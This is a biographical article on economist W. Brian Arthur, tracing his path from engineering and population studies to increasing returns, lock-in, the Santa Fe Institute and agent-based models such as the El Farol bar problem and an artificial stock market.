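# W. Brian Arthur: his career from engineering in Belfast to complexity economics

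## Education and first posts: engineering, operations research and population, 1945 to 1977

W. Brian Arthur (born 31 July 1945 in Belfast, Northern Ireland) is an economist who trained as an engineer. His theory of increasing returns explains how one product can take over a market when every new user makes it more attractive to the next. In 1988 he led the first research program of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre in New Mexico that studies systems with many interacting parts.

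Most of the dates below come from Arthur's résumé. The postdoctoral year and the detail that his consulting job filled two summers come from *Complexity*, a 1992 book by Waldrop, a science journalist who interviewed him. Some older biographical notes say Arthur was born in 1946, but Waldrop gives his age as 41 on 17 March 1987. If he had been born in July 1946, he would still have been 40.

| Years | Degree or post | Where |
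|---|---|---|
| 1966 | BSc, electrical engineering, first-class honours | Queen's University Belfast |
| 1967 | MA, operational research | University of Lancaster |
| 1969 | MA, mathematics | University of Michigan |
| 1969 and 1970 | Consultant, two summers | McKinsey & Company, Düsseldorf |
| 1973 | PhD, operations research; MA, economics | University of California, Berkeley |
| 1973–1974 | Postdoctoral researcher in economics | University of California, Berkeley |
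| 1974–1977 | Associate | Population Council, New York |
| 1977–1982 | Research scholar | International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), Austria |
| 1983–1996 | Morrison Professor of Economics and Population Studies | Stanford University |
| 1988–1989, 1995 | Director of the economics program | Santa Fe Institute |
| 1988–2006 | Member of the Science Board | Santa Fe Institute |
| 1994–2004 | Trustee | Santa Fe Institute |
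| From 1994 | Citibank Professor | Santa Fe Institute |
| In 2018 | Visiting researcher | PARC, formerly Xerox PARC |
| Present | External professor | Santa Fe Institute |

### From Belfast to the Ruhr

Arthur did well in his engineering exams at Queen's, but he later told the podcast What Got You There (*#179 W. Brian Arthur*) that he finished the four years unsure what engineering was. He went on to Lancaster to study operational research, which Americans call operations research. The field uses mathematics to find the best decision in a practical system, such as a factory schedule, a stock of goods or the controls of an aircraft in gusty air. He had British industry in mind. It was in terrible shape, he told Waldrop, and he thought science might help to reorganize it.

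He stayed at Lancaster for a year. Waldrop describes the professors there as stuffy and condescending, but on the podcast Arthur remembered liking everybody, though he found England formal. One professor wrote him a list of American universities. Michigan was first, and Arthur, lazy by his own account, chose it without looking further. He studied mathematics there for two years, then transferred to Berkeley, largely because of the weather.

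Between the two he spent the summer of 1969 in Düsseldorf with the management consultants McKinsey & Company, and he went back in 1970. McKinsey wanted someone with his training who could speak German. He worked on BASF, Deutsche Bank and Volkswagen. German companies had grown very large, and McKinsey was selling them American methods of organization, such as splitting a firm into separate profit centres.

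The consultants' way of working stayed with Arthur. A team would spend months inside one company, where somebody would suggest an explanation for what was happening and the others would go out and check it. As Arthur remembers it, the right course was fairly obvious by the end, and nobody had forced a ready-made solution on the client. As a former consultant, he is probably being kind to the profession, but he has described his own research method in much the same terms ever since.

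Arthur also traces his interest in economics to that first summer. His boss, George Taucher, drove him through the Ruhr one evening and told him who had owned each company they passed and how the whole district had built up over a century. Arthur told Waldrop that he saw all at once "that this was economics". He arrived in Berkeley determined to study it.

### What Berkeley taught as economics

He had time to do so because he had already met most of the requirements for a doctorate in operations research while at Michigan, and Berkeley's residence rules required him to stay another three years. He filled those years with economics courses, but they disappointed him because he had expected to study economies like the Ruhr's and was taught theorems instead.

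Two ideas from those courses matter for his later work. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a product or activity yields less than the last. Arthur uses coal as one example. Miners take the easy seams first, so each further ton costs more to dig. Hydroelectric power also becomes more expensive once engineers have dammed the best rivers.

When coal and water power compete to supply electricity, whichever gets ahead sees its costs rise, and some buyers switch to the other. The two end up sharing the market, and a small shift toward either one soon reverses. Economists call this resting point an equilibrium, a state in which nobody has a reason to change what they do, given what everyone else does. Diminishing returns pull the market back to it. Arthur's later work concerns markets without this pull, where getting ahead makes the next gain easier.

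Waldrop makes the Berkeley theory sound sillier than it was. He describes a doctrine in which no company ever grows big enough to dominate a market, then grants a paragraph later that its theorists had adapted it to monopoly, taxation and uncertainty. Arthur thought the theory was beautiful, but he complained that it left out history and that his teachers presented trivial observations as theorems. He kept taking economics courses and earned a master's degree in the subject in the same year as his doctorate.

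### A thesis on controls that act late

Arthur's doctoral thesis was a work of engineering mathematics. Waldrop calls it *Dynamic Programming as Applied to Time-Delayed Control Theory*, but Arthur lists it as *Optimal Control Theory with Time Delay* in *Selected Publications* and refers to it by that title again in a journal paper on the same subject, *Control of Linear Processes with Distributed Lags Using Dynamic Programming* (1977).

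He gave Waldrop the example of a shower in which the water responds to the tap half a minute late. To illustrate the problem with an invented model, let x(t) be how many degrees too hot the water is at step t, and u(t) the change the bather makes at the tap. If the tap acted by the next step, then x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and the bather could reach the right temperature in one move by correcting the whole gap. With one step of delay added, the rule becomes x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−1).

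Suppose the water starts 10 degrees too cold. The bather turns the tap up by 10, feels no change, and turns it up by 10 again. The first correction brings the water to the right temperature, but the second then makes it 10 degrees too hot. If he keeps correcting whatever gap he feels, the temperature gap runs −10, −10, 0, +10, +10, 0 and repeats. He can avoid this by subtracting the correction already in the pipe, so that u(t) = −x(t) − u(t−1). He then turns the tap once and waits, and the water reaches the right temperature and stays there.

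So a good rule for controlling a delayed system must take its past into account. Arthur proved this for a wide class of linear systems with delays in both the state and the control, where the penalty rises with the square of every deviation and every correction. The best control is a weighted sum of the present state, the past states and the past controls, which he calls the history of the system. He found the weights by dynamic programming, a method that starts with the last decision, works out the smallest penalty still to come from any history, and then steps backwards one decision at a time.

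Engineers could already solve the step-by-step version by treating each delayed quantity as an additional current quantity, but this produces huge matrices made up mostly of zeros and makes the form of the solution hard to see. Arthur's derivation avoided both drawbacks. By letting the time step shrink towards zero, he also obtained a feedback rule for a continuous problem in which the effects of control are spread out over time. Others had solved that problem only with a schedule fixed in advance.

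His adviser was the mathematician Stuart Dreyfus, whom he thanks in the paper. Arthur told Waldrop that Dreyfus taught him to keep simplifying a problem until he could handle it, and would not let him use elaborate mathematics for its own sake.

The last chapter of the thesis applied the method to population, where the delays are decades long. A government that reduces births today changes the size of school classes in about 10 years, the labour force in 20, the next generation of children in 30 and the number of pensioners in 60. Economists at the time mostly advised poor countries to set the right incentives and let parents respond. Arthur thought he could add the timing of these effects. He later called the chapter an engineer's approach and said "It was all just numbers."

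### The Population Council and the papers with McNicoll

In 1974 he joined the Population Council, a New York organization that supported research on family planning and economic development and liked to send its researchers into the field. Geoffrey McNicoll, an Australian demographer who had been a fellow student at Berkeley, brought him there. They wrote a series of papers together, three of which show how much Arthur's view of the subject changed.

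They published *Large-Scale Simulation Models in Population and Development: What Use to Planners?* in 1975. Such models link equations for births, migration, farming and jobs so that a planner can trace indirect effects, such as how cheaper farm credit changes the number of people leaving for the cities. Other researchers argued for and against the models, and McNicoll (1977) reviewed the exchange in *For and against large-scale simulation models in population and development*.

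The second paper, *Optimal Time Paths with Age-Dependence: A Theory of Population Policy* (1977), is the closest to the thesis. McNicoll had laid the groundwork in *On aggregative economic models and population policy* (1971), which set out what a theory of optimal economic and demographic growth would need, beginning with the ethical assumptions behind any measure of social welfare. The joint paper starts from a standard growth model, in which an economy makes a single good and people either consume it or save it as capital. Arthur and McNicoll gave both the population and the capital an age structure.

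The two halves of the model therefore have the same structure. Births add new people as investment adds new machines, and both then age. The planner controls the level of fertility and the rate of saving, and a change in either has effects long afterward. Specialists in age-structured control theory still cite the paper as an early application. At IIASA, Rogers (1977) divided population policy models of this kind into those meant to help planners with practical problems and those meant to give theoretical insight. The joint paper clearly belongs to the second group.

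The third paper, *An Analytical Survey of Population and Development in Bangladesh* (Arthur and McNicoll, 1978), looks very different and contains no model. Arthur and McNicoll tried to explain why women there still bore about seven children each, a generation after death rates had fallen, even though villagers themselves could see that land was running out.

Arthur and McNicoll doubted that parents were unaware of the choice. They also gave little weight to a lack of contraceptives. An experiment had saturated the Matlab district with supplies, but use peaked at 17 to 18 percent of married women after three months and fell below 10 percent after two years.

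Their answer was security. They cited a village study by Mead Cain, which found that a boy produced more than he consumed by the age of 12, had made up for all his earlier consumption by 15, and had made up for a sister's as well by 22. A wife, usually some years younger than her husband, could expect about ten years of widowhood, and if he died before a son was grown the family could easily lose its property. So it made sense for her to have sons early. High fertility harmed the wider community by lowering wages and exhausting the land, left young wives with more children than they wanted, and above all harmed the next generation. None of these groups could organize to object. In much of Asia the village might have done so for them, but in Bangladesh a man owed his duties to household, lineage and clan first and to his village last.

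Arthur and McNicoll explained the failure of government programs in the same way. Rich farmers won election to the committees of rural cooperatives, then took the cheap loans and lent the money at higher rates. The two argued that planners can judge a dam by its inputs and outputs, but that the real object of policy in village development is local politics. They proposed no package of measures because the government had so little control over the countryside, but they outlined two routes to stronger local organization, from Indonesia and rural China, and noted that both were harsh.

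By the definition given earlier, the Bangladesh they describe is close to an equilibrium. No family has a reason to change, given how the others behave, and the result is bad for nearly everyone. So in Bangladesh Arthur mainly gave up the belief that a planner could shift the equilibrium by adjusting a few incentives, rather than the idea of equilibrium itself. He told Waldrop that he came to see fertility as part of a self-consistent pattern of customs that differed in each culture, so two countries with the same income could have quite different birth rates.

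It is less clear how much of this he learned in the villages. Waldrop writes that the two men flew into Bangladesh in 1975, just after a coup, and spent six weeks there constantly interviewing villagers. In the paper, they say that they bring "no new evidence or data" and are marshalling what others had found. Both accounts can be true, since Waldrop adds that they read the anthropology and sociology journals after returning home, but the published argument rests on that reading. Only Waldrop reports that the study was banned in Bangladesh as soon as it appeared.

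Arthur dates his break with textbook economics to the weeks after that trip. He had stopped at the Berkeley economics department to look up a reference, leafed through the new course list and felt that the subject had changed, then realized that "economics hadn't changed. I had." His publications suggest a more gradual change. The optimal population paper and the article on delayed control both came out in 1977. His report *Stochastic Control for Linear Discrete-Time Distributed-Lag Models* (1977) extended the method to systems that planners can observe only imperfectly, and listed economic and population planning among its uses. He may have written some of this before the trip, since journals are slow to publish. Decades later, on the podcast, he gave another starting point, saying that positive feedback in the economy had already interested him as a student at Berkeley. In 1977 he left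 New York for IIASA, still working on both control theory and population.

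## Increasing returns at IIASA and Stanford, and the dispute over credit

IIASA is a research institute in a palace near Vienna where American and Soviet scientists could work together during the Cold War. Arthur first visited in 1976 and, according to IIASA's profile of him, eagerly returned the next year to join the staff. His ideas about increasing returns grew out of reading he did alongside his work on control theory and population.

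Arthur (1994), in the preface to *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, dates his serious interest in increasing returns to 1979. That spring he had eight weeks' leave in Hawaii and read whatever molecular biology he could find, including Jacques Monod on chemical reactions that reinforce themselves and can go in more than one direction. Back in Vienna he read the physicists Ilya Prigogine and Hermann Haken. In all this work, small chance events could decide an outcome instead of averaging away, and Arthur saw that the common cause was positive feedback, which economists call increasing returns. He says he worked out most of his approach within a few weeks that October and November.

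Alfred Marshall saw in the nineteenth century that if several firms have falling costs, one of them ends up with the market, but he could not say which. Arthur's idea was to add random events to the model and work out the odds of each outcome, instead of looking for a single right answer.

### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

He applied the idea to technologies because he knew from engineering that a new technology usually arrives in several rival versions. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined two new technologies, A and B, replacing an obsolete one. People must choose between them when their old machine wears out. They take whichever pays them more at that moment and keep it. Half of them are R-types, who lean towards A, and half are S-types, who lean towards B. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which people choose.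 Arthur called the circumstances that determine this order "small events".

In an invented example, an R-type gets 10 from A plus 0.5 for every earlier user of A, and 8 from B plus 0.5 for every earlier user of B. For an S-type, the 10 and 8 are swapped. At first everyone buys their favourite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of heads against tails.

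Once A is 5 users ahead, though, those extra users are worth 2.5 to an S-type, which is more than the 2 by which he prefers B. The result is lock-in, where every new adopter buys A and B cannot recover unaided. B wins in the same way if it gets 5 ahead. A fair coin takes 25 tosses on average to put one side 5 ahead, so the market locks in after an average of 25 arrivals, and each product wins half the time.

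A process like this is path dependent, meaning that its final outcome depends on the order of early events. Under diminishing returns, with each earlier user taking 0.5 away instead of adding it, the order would not affect the outcome. Both types of buyer would choose the rival of any product that got 5 ahead, and after 1,000 buyers each product would have almost exactly half the market.

Lock-in also limits what a government can do. Just after A locks in, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 to each buyer of B would bring the S-types back to B. Twenty buyers later, the payment would have to exceed 10.5. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to the loser achieve nothing, while large ones may drive out the winner.

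Now suppose S-types get 12 from B instead of 10. Averaged over both types, B gives 1 more than A when they have equal numbers of users, so B is the better product. A now needs a lead of 9 to win over the S-types, while B still needs a lead of 5 to win over the R-types. The chance that A takes the market despite being worse is B's required lead divided by the sum of the two leads, which is 5/14, or about 36 percent.

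| Version of the example | Lead A needs | Lead B needs | Chance that A wins | Average arrivals before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even payoffs | 5 | 5 | 50% | 25 |
| S-types get 12 from B | 9 | 5 | 36% | 45 |
| S-types get 20 from B | 25 | 5 | 17% | 125 |
| Even payoffs, but 60% of arrivals are R-types | 5 | 5 | 88% | 19 |

The 88 percent comes from the formula for a gambler playing a biased game, which the online guide *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* applies to this case.

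The bigger B's advantage, the less often chance leads the market to A, and if both types of buyer preferred B from the start, B would win every time. But Arthur also showed that a market can settle on the worse technology without luck. Suppose all buyers are alike, and A is worth 10 plus 0.5 for each earlier user of A, while B is worth 8 plus 1 for each earlier user of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. After 100 buyers, A is worth 60, but B would have been worth 108 if they had all chosen it.

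Arthur acknowledged that the model leaves out a lot. Nobody owns or prices A or B, and buyers do not think about what later buyers will do. If the gains from extra users run out, both products may survive. He also gave real cases of products sharing a market. For example, two kinds of cotton-spinning machine divided the market until the 1920s because they suited different grades of cotton. The final version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), covers buyers who try to predict what others will choose, which can make lock-in more likely.

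### The urn theorem

The coin-toss model was the simple case. Arthur also wanted a general result for any market in which current shares affect the next sale, but he needed help to get it. In 1981 the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told him about the Pólya process, which starts with one red and one white ball in an urn. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it can settle at any value between 0 and 1.

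In the Pólya process, the chance of adding red always equals red's current share. Arthur wanted to let that chance be any function of the share. He guessed the result but could not prove it, and neither could the probability theorists he asked. His office mate at IIASA, the Soviet mathematician Yuri Ermoliev, saw how to turn the problem into one that probability theorists already understood. Ermoliev's protégé Yuri Kaniovski worked out the proof, and the three published it in the Soviet journal *Kibernetika* in 1983.

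Under the theorem, the shares eventually settle at a point where the chance of gaining the next unit equals the current share. They settle only at stable points, where a share that is slightly too high tends to fall back. If the chance is one half whatever the shares, the theorem reduces to the ordinary law of large numbers for a fair coin. Arthur can therefore describe the result on his résumé as a generalization of that law.

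Franchini and Balzan (2022), in *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns*, give an example in which each new customer asks three earlier buyers what they bought and goes with the majority. A product with 60 percent of the market then has a 64.8 percent chance of winning the next sale, so its share tends to grow. An even split cannot last, and one product eventually takes the whole market. If customers follow the majority only 90 percent of the time, the leader's share settles at about 85 percent. If they follow it less than five times in six, the market returns to an even split. Positive feedback therefore has to be fairly strong to produce a lasting winner.

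After Arthur and his colleagues published their article, someone passed them a 1980 paper by the American probability theorists Bruce Hill, David Lane and Bill Sudderth, who had already solved much the same problem for two colours. The IIASA theorem covers any number of colours and uses a different method. Arthur tells this story himself, and says they later borrowed some of the Americans' techniques.

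### A Stanford chair and a paper nobody would print

Arthur moved to Stanford in 1982. The next year, aged 37, he became Dean and Virginia Morrison Professor of Economics and Population Studies. According to his résumé, he was the youngest holder of an endowed chair at the university. (Dean was Mr Morrison's first name, though some pages about Arthur mistake it for an office he held.) He co-founded and chaired the Morrison Institute, a centre for population studies, and spent much of his first three years reorganizing the university's work in demography. He held the chair until 1996.

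He wrote up the competing-technologies paper in the summer of 1983, on a return visit to IIASA. It took six years to reach a journal, and IIASA counts 14 rewrites. Arthur writes on the *Increasing Returns* page of his website that four top journals turned it down. His preface differs slightly, listing four submissions to three journals: the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review* again under new editors, and the *Economic Journal*, which published it in 1989 after a second appeal.

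Arthur's own explanation for the paper's rejection is less dramatic than the one journalists later told. By his account, he had kept the mathematics simple enough for undergraduates to follow, so the paper was too easy to impress anyone as a technical exercise. It also did not solve any problem that economists already recognized as theirs. Two mainstream journals rejected a second paper, on how industries cluster in one region by historical chance, partly on the ground that it belonged in regional economics. It came out in *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 1990.

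Arthur did have an ally at Stanford, the economic historian Paul David, who had written about history and increasing returns in a 1975 book. Arthur was already using the QWERTY typewriter keyboard as an example in talks, and David raised the usual objection that people would have switched if something better existed. They argued about it for two years. David then researched the history, and his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* became a classic. Arthur credits it with making path dependence familiar to economists. He adds, a little ruefully, that many people then thought he had formalized David's ideas.

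His luck improved in 1987. He received a Guggenheim fellowship to study increasing returns, and the Stanford economist and Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow invited him to Santa Fe.

### Krugman against the legend

Waldrop portrayed Arthur in these years as an outsider whom the economics profession refused to listen to, and in January 1998 John Cassidy told a similar story in *The New Yorker*. The economist Paul Krugman responded angrily in *The Legend of Arthur*, a column for the online magazine *Slate*, calling the story "pure fiction". He wrote that increasing returns was an old idea, that nobody had stubbornly opposed it, and that Arthur had little to do with its revival.

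Krugman could point to about 140 papers on increasing returns that mainstream journals had published by 1987. Waldrop describes a Norwegian trade theorist who was baffled by Arthur's ideas in 1979, but the theorist, Victor Norman, had a textbook in proof at the time with a chapter on the subject. Krugman also compiled a year-by-year list, *An Increasing Returns Chronology*. Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz published their influential model in 1977, Krugman applied models of this kind to trade in 1979, and Paul Romer had finished a dissertation on increasing returns and growth by 1983. For most years, Krugman describes Arthur as still thinking about increasing returns. This is funny but a bit unfair, since Arthur had lectured on competing technologies at a conference in Caracas in July 1981.

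*Slate* ran the replies as *Krugman's Life of Brian*, a symposium that Krugman's web page dates to 30 January. Collins (2022) reports in *The outsider to the narrow-minded profession* that Cassidy, Waldrop and Arrow all wrote in, and that most of the letters defended Arthur as someone who had always given others credit. The quotation site Quotewise has two sentences by Arrow, presumably from his letter, in which he complained that Krugman's attack was "directed at a statement made neither by Arthur nor by Cassidy".

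Much of the dispute comes from conflating the claims that Arthur discovered increasing returns, that he worked out how chance selects among the possible outcomes, and that he changed economics.

Arthur did not discover increasing returns, and Arrow is right that he never claimed to in his published work. The first footnote of the 1983 paper calls the study of equilibrium under increasing returns "a vigorous literature" and cites Krugman, Thomas Schelling and Michael Spence. The preface also credits Krugman, Elhanan Helpman and Romer. Arthur's résumé is less careful and says he pioneered "the modern approach" to the whole subject. Krugman reports that he asked Waldrop why the others were missing, and that Waldrop said he had learned of some of them but including them would have distorted his story.

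The claim about chance is the strongest of the three. In his *Foreword* to Arthur's book, Arrow (1994) traced increasing returns back to Adam Smith. He considered Arthur's papers distinctive in following a market through time and in letting random events affect where it ends up. Arrow was a supporter of Arthur's, but his description fits the 1983 paper.

Krugman replied, with some justification, that the mathematics resembled Schelling's from the 1970s. Schelling drew curves showing how many people will join an activity given how many already have, and looked for the points where the two numbers match. The same method finds the resting points in the urn theorem. Arthur and his co-authors added a proof that a random process ends at one of these resting points, and the coin-toss model also gives the odds of each outcome.

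Krugman also complained that Arthur ignored the difficulties that had led economists to play down increasing returns. The main difficulty is that if bigger firms always have lower costs, a market of many small competitors cannot survive, so the theorist has to explain how a few large firms set prices. Arthur did avoid this problem by assuming that nobody owns the technologies, which is a fair assumption for a keyboard layout but a poor one for software that a company owns.

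The credit for changing trade and growth theory belongs mostly to the people in Krugman's chronology. Arthur's influence is easier to see in the study of technology and economic history, though he shares it with David. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page reports that the 1989 article has more than 13,000 citations and credits it with showing that markets pick the best technology only under certain conditions. Page may be partial, since he and Arthur both belong to the Santa Fe Institute, but the citations are real evidence that the article has been widely used.

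The remaining question is whether the profession was closed to Arthur. He and Krugman agree that economists had long neglected increasing returns, and largely agree on why. Krugman wrote in *How I Work* that trade theorists had avoided the subject because they thought it too hard to model. The two disagree about the 1980s, and the best-known evidence that the profession was closed to him then is weak. At a lunch in Berkeley in March 1987, two economists told Arthur that increasing returns do not exist. In Arthur's preface, one of them adds that if they did, every small industry would want a hand-out. In Waldrop's version, which Collins quotes, the economist says with a grin that "we'd have to outlaw them", and Waldrop calls it an insider's joke.

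Journals did reject Arthur's work, and even Krugman's chronology includes the first rejection. But 140 published papers make a ban on the subject unlikely. Editors probably accepted increasing returns in the form trade theorists used, but did not know what to do with a model that had no prices and a random winner. Collins also finds the outsider label odd for a man who had a Stanford chair at 37 and Arrow's support.

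### How often does the worse product win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis question how much lock-in matters. In an encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw, they argue that it is important only if it leaves people with something worse than they could have had. If the winner is as good as the alternatives, the fact that it won by accident hardly affects anyone's welfare. They think lock-in to a worse option is rare.

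Arthur's model cannot settle this, because the 36 percent in the example depends entirely on the inputs. The answer has to come from real cases, which are difficult to judge because the losing technology never got the development that the winner did. Arthur suggested that steam cars might have been better than petrol ones. He cited a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and use fuel that cost no more. But that engine was a design on paper, and Arthur warned readers to be cautious about such engineering claims.

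He was less cautious about QWERTY, which he called "manifestly inefficient" for touch-typing. He mentioned a report that August Dvorak's rival layout of 1932 was 35 percent faster. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the evidence for Dvorak in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). In 2013 the economist Neil Kay went further, arguing in *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins* that the layout's success was no accident. Arthur published a comment on Kay's paper the same year.

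Arthur had already conceded much of Kay's case in his 1983 paper. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes, the inventor, found that an alphabetical keyboard made his machine jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the typing bars come up from different directions. Arthur listed QWERTY among technologies that people first adopted "for sound engineering reasons" and then could not leave when conditions changed. He also remarked that this kind of lock-in, the most common, fits none of his models. So the theory's most famous example does not illustrate the coin-toss model. Lock-in explains why typists still use Sholes's layout on machines that have no bars to jam, but not why he chose it.

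## The first research program at the Santa Fe Institute

Arthur led the Santa Fe Institute's first research program, on the economy, which opened in August 1988. He belongs to the institute's Founders Society but did not found it. He first heard of it in April 1987, when Kenneth Arrow stopped him at Stanford and invited him to a September meeting at the institute. Most of this story comes from Arthur's own later accounts, in his article *Kenneth Arrow and nonequilibrium economics* (2018) and his talk *Some Background to Complexity Economics* (2023).

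John Reed, the head of Citicorp, had been urging the new institute to do something about economics, and he later paid for the program. The physicist Philip Anderson asked Arrow to bring ten economists to meet about ten scientists. Arrow's group included Larry Summers, Thomas Sargent and William Brock. Anderson's included the physicist Doyne Farmer, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist John Holland.

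They met for ten days, with one talk each morning and one each afternoon. The scientists wanted to know why economists clung to perfect rationality. Arrow asked in return why physicists called a problem solved when the system had not settled into a steady state. The scientists left with more respect for a difficulty they did not have in physics. An ion in a crystal responds to the ions around it, but people also respond to what they expect others to do. Arthur's two best-known Santa Fe models deal with this difficulty.

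The institute's Science Board decided to follow the meeting with a long-term program and asked Holland and Arthur to lead it. Holland could not get away from Michigan, though he did come for a couple of months, so Arthur led the program alone, overseen by Arrow, Anderson and the physicist David Pines. Arthur brought in Yuri Ermoliev, his co-author on the urn theorem, and David Lane, one of the Americans who had proved much the same result first.

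The group had Citibank's money and a former convent to work in, but had not agreed on a subject. Arrow suggested chaos theory, which did not appeal to Arthur. After three or four weeks of debate in the convent kitchen, Arthur phoned Arrow to ask how daring they could be. Arrow called Anderson, who called Reed. The answer was that they could do what they liked, as long as it dealt with the foundations of economics and was not conventional. Arthur compares this to the Vatican asking Luther's order to rethink theology. He has told the story several times in nearly the same words.

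The group decided to stop assuming equilibrium. Arthur's *Complexity, the Santa Fe approach, and non-equilibrium economics* explains that economists had chosen many of their assumptions because these guaranteed an equilibrium and a solution that could be worked out on paper. The group would take standard problems, make the assumptions more realistic and see how the answers changed. At the end of the first year they had no papers to show, and Arthur was glum. Arrow told him they had got further than the Cowles Foundation, a famous centre of mathematical economics, had in its first year.

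*Kenneth Joseph Arrow* (Levin and Dixit, 2023) credits Arrow and Arthur with founding the program. Arthur says Arrow did none of the research but protected it, which was generous because Arrow had made his name with proofs about equilibrium.

Arthur directed the program a second time in 1995 and served the institute as Citibank Professor, trustee and member of its Science Board. Steven Durlauf became the program's co-director in 1996, according to Hachette Book Group's *W. Brian Arthur*. The dates of some of Arthur's appointments are uncertain. His résumé lists the Science Board under a heading that starts in 1988 but gives 1987 as the year he joined. The Santa Fe Institute's page *W. Brian Arthur* lists 18 years on that board, which fits 1988 to 2006. The résumé also gives his dates as External Professor as "1998-1994", where 1998 is presumably an error for 1988.

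### The bar problem

Arthur presented the better known of the two models to the American Economic Association in 1994, in a session that Paul Krugman chaired. The model appeared that year in the *American Economic Review*, which had twice rejected his paper on competing technologies.

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that used to have Irish music on Thursdays. In Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), 100 people each decide every week whether to go. The evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if he expects fewer than 60 and stays home if he expects more.

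If everyone forecasts that 40 people will go, all 100 go, and if everyone forecasts 80, nobody does. A forecast that everyone shares therefore turns out wrong, whatever method produced it. People's forecasts have to differ, and no one can work out the right one without knowing which forecasts the others are using.

Arthur wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each simulated person a random selection of, say, 6, 12 or 23 of them. Suppose the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. A rule that repeats last week's figure predicts 35, and one that takes its mirror image around 50 predicts 65. A rule that repeats the figure from two weeks ago predicts 22, and one that repeats the figure from five weeks ago predicts 76. Someone with these four rules follows whichever has been the most accurate so far. After each Thursday he updates the rules' accuracy scores and may switch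 to a different rule.

Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. Of the rules in use at any time, about 40 percent predicted more than 60 and about 60 percent predicted fewer, although people kept changing which rules they used. Regular cycles disappeared because if a crowd came every third week, people whose rules picked up the pattern would stay home that week and break it.

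Arthur explained the average with an example in which 70 percent of the rules in use predict a crowd, so only 30 people come. Rules that predicted about 30 then look accurate, so more people follow them and attendance rises. He admitted that this argument was hard to turn into a proof. The rules also have to vary enough, because if they all predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

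Game theory gives the same average without a simulation. Arthur noted that the bar problem has a Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium between players' strategies) in which each person predicts a crowd with probability 0.4, so 60 people come on average. Zambrano (2004) found all such equilibria and showed mathematically how the simulated people's learning produces attendance like that in equilibrium. The bar is therefore a poor example of an economy without an equilibrium. Arthur himself acknowledged in the abstract of his working paper, *Inductive Reasoning, Bounded Rationality and the Bar Problem* (1994), that beliefs which never settle down still form "an equilibrium pattern" together. The simulation is more useful as an account of how people could reach this average attendance with rules of thumb.

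Physicists were more interested in how far attendance swings around the average. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang adapted the bar problem into the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and the smaller side wins. Each player remembers which side won the last m rounds and has a few fixed tables, each giving a choice for every possible history. Moro explains in *The Minority Game* that the size of the swings depends on the number of possible histories, 2^m, divided by the number of players.

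With a memory of two rounds there are only 16 possible tables, so in a large game many players hold the same ones and choose the same side. They then do worse than if they had tossed coins. Players do best when the ratio is about one half, which for 101 players means a memory of five or six rounds. The losing side is then smaller than it would be if they tossed coins, even though each player pursues only his own interest. This advantage disappears when memories are very long.

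### A stock market inside a computer

The bar problem is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many decision-makers follow their own rules and the researcher watches the overall pattern. The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling* traces the idea to work older than the Santa Fe program, such as Thomas Schelling's 1971 checkerboard, on which a mild preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregated districts.

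The program's larger model was an artificial stock market. Robert Lucas had published a theory of share prices in 1978 in which all investors are identical. Arthur admired it but noticed that identical investors would all want to buy or all want to sell, so nobody would ever trade. He and Holland decided to simulate Lucas's market on a computer with investors who could differ. They worked on it with the economist Blake LeBaron, the physicist Richard Palmer, and the computer scientist Paul Tayler. Sargent bet that the simulated market would settle into Lucas's solution.

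Sources give different dates for the first version of the artificial stock market. Arthur, Holland and colleagues (1996), in *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market*, say the market had existed since 1989, while *ASM documentation*, a guide to the software, dates it to the early 1990s. LeBaron, in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market*, says an early version ran in both periods.

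In the 1996 version, 25 traders divide their money between a bond with fixed interest and a stock with a fluctuating dividend. Each trader forecasts next period's price plus dividend, then works out how many shares he wants:

shares wanted = (forecast − (1 + r) × price) / risk

Here r is the interest rate, and the risk term grows with the trader's dislike of risk and his uncertainty about the forecast. There is one share per trader, and the computer finds the price at which the traders' total demand equals the number of shares. Suppose r is 10 percent, the risk term is 1 and the average forecast is 111. The price is then 100. A trader who forecasts 113 wants three shares, and one who forecasts 110 wants none. If everyone forecasts 111, everyone keeps one share and nobody trades, just as in Lucas's theory.

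Each trader has 100 forecasting rules that apply under different conditions. One rule might forecast that if the price has risen for three periods and is not too high compared with the dividend, next period's price plus dividend will be 96 percent of today's. In the experiments, the conditions drew on 12 yes-or-no facts. Six compared the price with the dividend, and four compared it with its own recent averages. Using the second kind is called technical trading, which means forecasting from past prices. The last two facts gave traders no information, since one was always true and the other always false. They were included to show how often traders would use a fact by chance alone.

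Traders learn by relying on whichever rules have been accurate. They also occasionally replace their worst rules through Holland's genetic algorithm, which makes new rules by altering old ones or combining parts of two. The main experiment compared slow and faster replacement, with 25 runs of 250,000 periods for each.

| | Slow revision | Faster revision |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between rounds of new rules | 1,000 periods | 250 periods |
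| Price | Close to the standard theory | Temporary bubbles and crashes |
| Technical trading | Dies out | Takes hold and persists |
| Shares traded per 10,000 periods | 2,461 | 7,784 |
| Standard deviation of returns | 2.1002 | 2.1007 |
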